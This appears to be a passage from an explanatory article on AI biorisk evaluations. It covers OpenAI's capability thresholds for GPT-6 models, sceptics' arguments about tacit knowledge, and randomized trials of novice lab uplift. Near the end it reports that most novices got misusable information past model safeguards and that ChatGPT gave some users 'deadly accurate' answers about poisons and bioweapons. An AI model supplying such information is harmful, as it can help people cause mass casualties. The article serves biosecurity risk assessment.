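OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, gives the fullest recent account of the rating. OpenAI now gives "indicative thresholds", scores above which it treats a test result as pointing towards high capability. It also reports a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that refusals do not make a model look less capable than it is.

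| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36% | 48% | 63% |

TroubleshootingBench is a newer test with 156 questions about procedures that scientists have used themselves and that are not available online. Astra passed three of the four thresholds but missed the one for ProtocolQA, the test that had provided the best evidence of deep research's limits 19 months earlier. OpenAI decided to treat the model as high risk as a precaution.

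The published thresholds answer one of the complaints about the February 2025 rating, which people outside OpenAI had to take largely on trust. They also give that rating some support in hindsight, because deep research's scores of 28% on ProtocolQA and 72% on tacit knowledge are both below the new thresholds. OpenAI has changed the virology test too much for a comparison. But ChatGPT agent was also below those two thresholds when OpenAI decided to treat it as high, so they cannot replace judgement. Their meaning is also not entirely stable, since OpenAI now describes 54% on ProtocolQA as the 80th-percentile expert score but in 2025 called the same figure the experts' consensus.

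OpenAI added that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". Righetti had wanted such studies in 2024 before OpenAI ruled out high risk. The company now assumes high risk, and favourable laboratory results could be a reason to lower the rating.

OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as determining that both "meet" the high threshold for biology and chemistry. That sounds firmer than saying OpenAI treats them as high, but it may only be shorthand. In September, OpenAI also said in its summary that GPT-6 Astra reached the high level, but described the rating as a precaution in the detailed biology section.

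The new models' results do not suggest a sudden advance that would explain firmer wording. Mowshowitz noted that scores on the tests for high capability had slipped slightly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no clear jump in biological capability.

The argument has since moved from whether OpenAI can rule out high risk to whether it can rule out critical risk. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was not critical in biology because the model stayed below the thresholds on four tests of biological prediction, most of them new. The company acknowledged that several of those thresholds were hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Mowshowitz thought the GPT-6.2 models probably didn't deserve a critical rating in biology, but he was not confident.

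## The criticism that test scores do not show real danger

Righetti and Greenblatt thought OpenAI's tests were too weak to rule out danger, but other critics think tests of this kind are too weak to show that a model is dangerous. They argue that written questions measure what a model knows, while a lack of laboratory skill, materials or intent is a bigger obstacle to an attack than a lack of knowledge. Researchers have since run several trials with novices that provide evidence about laboratory skill.

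### What an attacker needs besides knowledge

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made a detailed version of the argument about three months before the deep research card appeared. It reviewed the public research on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. Its 13 authors included academics, policy researchers and staff of two AI developers, Cohere and Mistral.

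Peppin and colleagues described an attack as a chain of steps. Someone has to want to cause harm, form an idea, find the biological information, turn it into living material, grow and test that material, and release it. A chatbot mostly helps with information, which comes early in the chain. The attacker still needs specialist training, equipment and materials. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

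This argument is strong if a later step is very hard and the model cannot help with it. A person with a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work has at most a 1% chance of succeeding overall, even with perfect information. It is weaker if the model also makes the laboratory work easier, for example by explaining why an experiment failed. In December 2024 Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had examined this link.

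Peppin and colleagues also insisted on comparing models with the internet. In one early exercise, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but the exercise had no comparison group. The research institute RAND then randomly assigned 45 people to teams with either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and the teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI's GPT-4 study, with 100 participants, also found no significant improvement. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available models did not meaningfully increase the risk, though they noted the limited sample sizes. Their conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

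The other part of the argument is that few people want to carry out an attack. In Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said people should first ask why there is so little terrorism, and answered that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar point about experts. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

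Neither Batalis nor Manheim dismissed the danger. Batalis said there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks to learn from, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier. This uncertainty also limits how confident a sceptic can be. Manheim did not know how far off AI-designed pathogens were and found that "very, very worrying". Both thought most of the useful precautions lie outside AI, such as checking orders for custom DNA, which American law did not then require. If the difficulty of getting materials is a major barrier, its strength depends on controls like these.

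### Questions written to capture tacit knowledge

Sceptics often base this criticism on tacit knowledge. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill, including muscle memory and sense memory, comes from hands-on mentorship, and that reading the entire internet cannot replace that training.

SecureBio designed its Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025, to measure this kind of knowledge. The questions cover troubleshooting laboratory work and are difficult even for expert virologists who can use the internet. Guessing rarely works, because a test-taker must pick out every correct statement from a list. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties, and o3 outperformed 94% of them. The human average on OpenAI's virology questions for deep research was much higher, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

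Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher who worked on the test, told Transformer that the result initially shocked his team. He came to think that people call such knowledge "tacit" because they need years of experience to connect all the separate pieces and hold them in their heads, while a model can hold them all without that experience. In his view, much of what specialists regard as experience is written down, but scattered across more sources than anyone could read and remember.

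Götting's explanation covers only part of what "tacit knowledge" means. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio, 2026) distinguishes expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't from physical skill and from know-how that a team shares. Götting's explanation fits expert judgement well, but a written test cannot measure whether someone has steady hands or can keep a sample free of contamination.

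Jia and colleagues reply that physical skill is the easier part. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They also argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills. They cite the many ordinary people who learn laboratory work, including the 7,500 students who enter an international biology competition each year. Most students have teachers and working laboratories, though, so their success is weaker evidence that someone working alone could learn the same skills.

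If beginners can learn the physical skills in weeks and a model can supply the expert judgement, beginners with a model should do much better in a laboratory than beginners without one. Active Site, a nonprofit research group in Massachusetts, tested this prediction in the summer of 2025.

### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti, who criticized OpenAI's 2024 tests, was one of the two senior authors.

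Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many of them resembled the student with basic training in OpenAI's definition of high risk. They worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

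The five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive and growing, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. Together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which Active Site registered in advance, was completing the middle three tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

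| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24–2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74–2.62 |

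One fewer person completed the core tasks with models than without. The models' clearest benefit was in cell culture, where participants who had them succeeded about six days sooner. A P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if models made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 5%. The cell culture result was significant only among the 128 people who attended regularly. Hong and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement and make significance easier to reach, so this is suggestive evidence of a modest benefit.

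The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Active Site tracked within the tasks. To use more of this information, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to language models raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, a moderate disadvantage, to 2.62, and the estimated probability that language models help at all is about 86%. The pooled estimate depends on the assumption that results on one task are informative about the others. The interval for the main outcome also happens to end at 2.62, but it comes from a separate analysis.

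### What the trial can and cannot exclude

A non-significant result means that chance alone could plausibly explain the difference between the groups, so models may still have had an effect. The interval for the main outcome is wide because only nine people completed all three tasks. The data are compatible with a ratio of 0.24, which would mean that models cut the success rate by three quarters, and with a ratio of 2.62, which would mean that they raised it from the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

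The trial is more informative about how many novices succeed. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with models. The ratio between those predictions, about 2.25, is within the trial's interval, so the trial cannot rule it out. But 4 of the 77 people with models succeeded, so the true success rate with models is probably between about 2% and 13%, well below 27%. Most novices in the trial failed with or without a model.

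The mid-2025 results also make a very large effect, such as a fivefold uplift, implausible for the models of that time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This fits the sceptics' picture of a chain, since the forecasters expected a large improvement in laboratory skill to increase the overall danger by less.

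The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help. Righetti wrote in a post for METR (2026), the AI testing organisation he had joined, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. He noted that 40% of the participants given models never uploaded an image, although pictures can help a model to diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture, so light use does not fully explain the weak results.

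### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis that complicates the view that the low success rate proves physical skill was the barrier. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and a fourth researcher, Jon Sanders, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which starts with a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. Sixty participants with models got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used them. By their last attempt, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of these succeeded. That is a 41% success rate for the hands-on part, compared with about 21% using the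 original count. The participants with workable plans may also have been more careful, so 41% could be too high for novices in general.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. This weakens the claim that laboratory skill is a fixed barrier, but it supports the sceptics' complaint about test scores. o3, one of the models that novices could consult in the trial, had outperformed nearly all the virologists on SecureBio's test, but a high score did not guarantee that a novice would get correct advice on a practical task. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer.

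### Smaller studies in the laboratory and on the computer

Another laboratory study was much smaller but tested a tool closer to the product OpenAI assessed in February 2025. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. Five could use the internet, while the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model and were encouraged to use its deep research mode. Their task was a routine three-day experiment with harmless bacteria.

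Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, dividing the ten people at random would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

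The study's observations are more useful than its counts. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could handle audio and video often told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Using o1 with deep research seemed to solve this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how a model helps or hinders people, rather than aim mainly for statistical significance.

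Results are very different when novices work only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat specialists who had only the internet, but this comparison is rough because the specialists had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

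The models often scored higher by themselves than the novices using them. Righetti had worried that testing a model alone would understate what a person could do with it, but in this study such tests would often have overstated what novices could do. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of participants had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

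The two larger trials used models from roughly the same period, so the type of work probably explains much of the difference in their results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, also concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no clear sign of this in cell culture, the only task where enough people succeeded for it to check.

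### Why a mid-2025 trial does not settle the matter

The best models of late 2026 are more capable than those Active Site's participants used. SecureBio reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. o3 had scored 43.8% about a year and a half earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test, but worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio excluded refused questions from the scores and tested a version with the biology classifiers turned off, so the results reflect the model's knowledge and not the help an ordinary user would get.

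These are still test scores, and high scores in 2025 did not translate into success in the laboratory. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial by Rodriguez and colleagues is better evidence of change. It found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, repeating the trial with current models could show a larger benefit. But participants might still fail in the laboratory even with correct advice.

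OpenAI's recent laboratory tests are closer to real laboratory practice than a multiple-choice exam, but they measure models working by themselves, so they do not show what a novice could do with a model's help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a benchmark, introduced in November 2026, of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes another evaluation, for which the firm Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless stand-in organisms.

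Trials with people are slow. Active Site's took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared. In his proposal for METR, Righetti recommends running such trials about every six months and using them to check what the faster written tests mean. He wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. He accepts a few months of uncertainty only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is not possible once people have downloaded the model.

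### Evidence about motive

None of these trials measured how many people would want to use a model for an attack. The Wall Street Journal provided some evidence on this in July 2026, when it reported that "hundreds" of people around the world had asked ChatGPT the previous summer how to make poisons and biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarised the report for the technology site Gizmodo. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to the Journal's unnamed sources.

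OpenAI banned the users but did not alert the authorities. The company said it refers such cases to the police when it considers the danger credible and real.

Hundreds of people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and someone may ask a question out of curiosity or to test the product. An accurate answer about a poison also reveals little about whether the person asking could make a biological weapon. But the sceptics' reassurance rests partly on how few people have both the wish to do harm and the ability to do it. Some people were at least asking, so there would be less reason for reassurance if models came to provide more of the ability.
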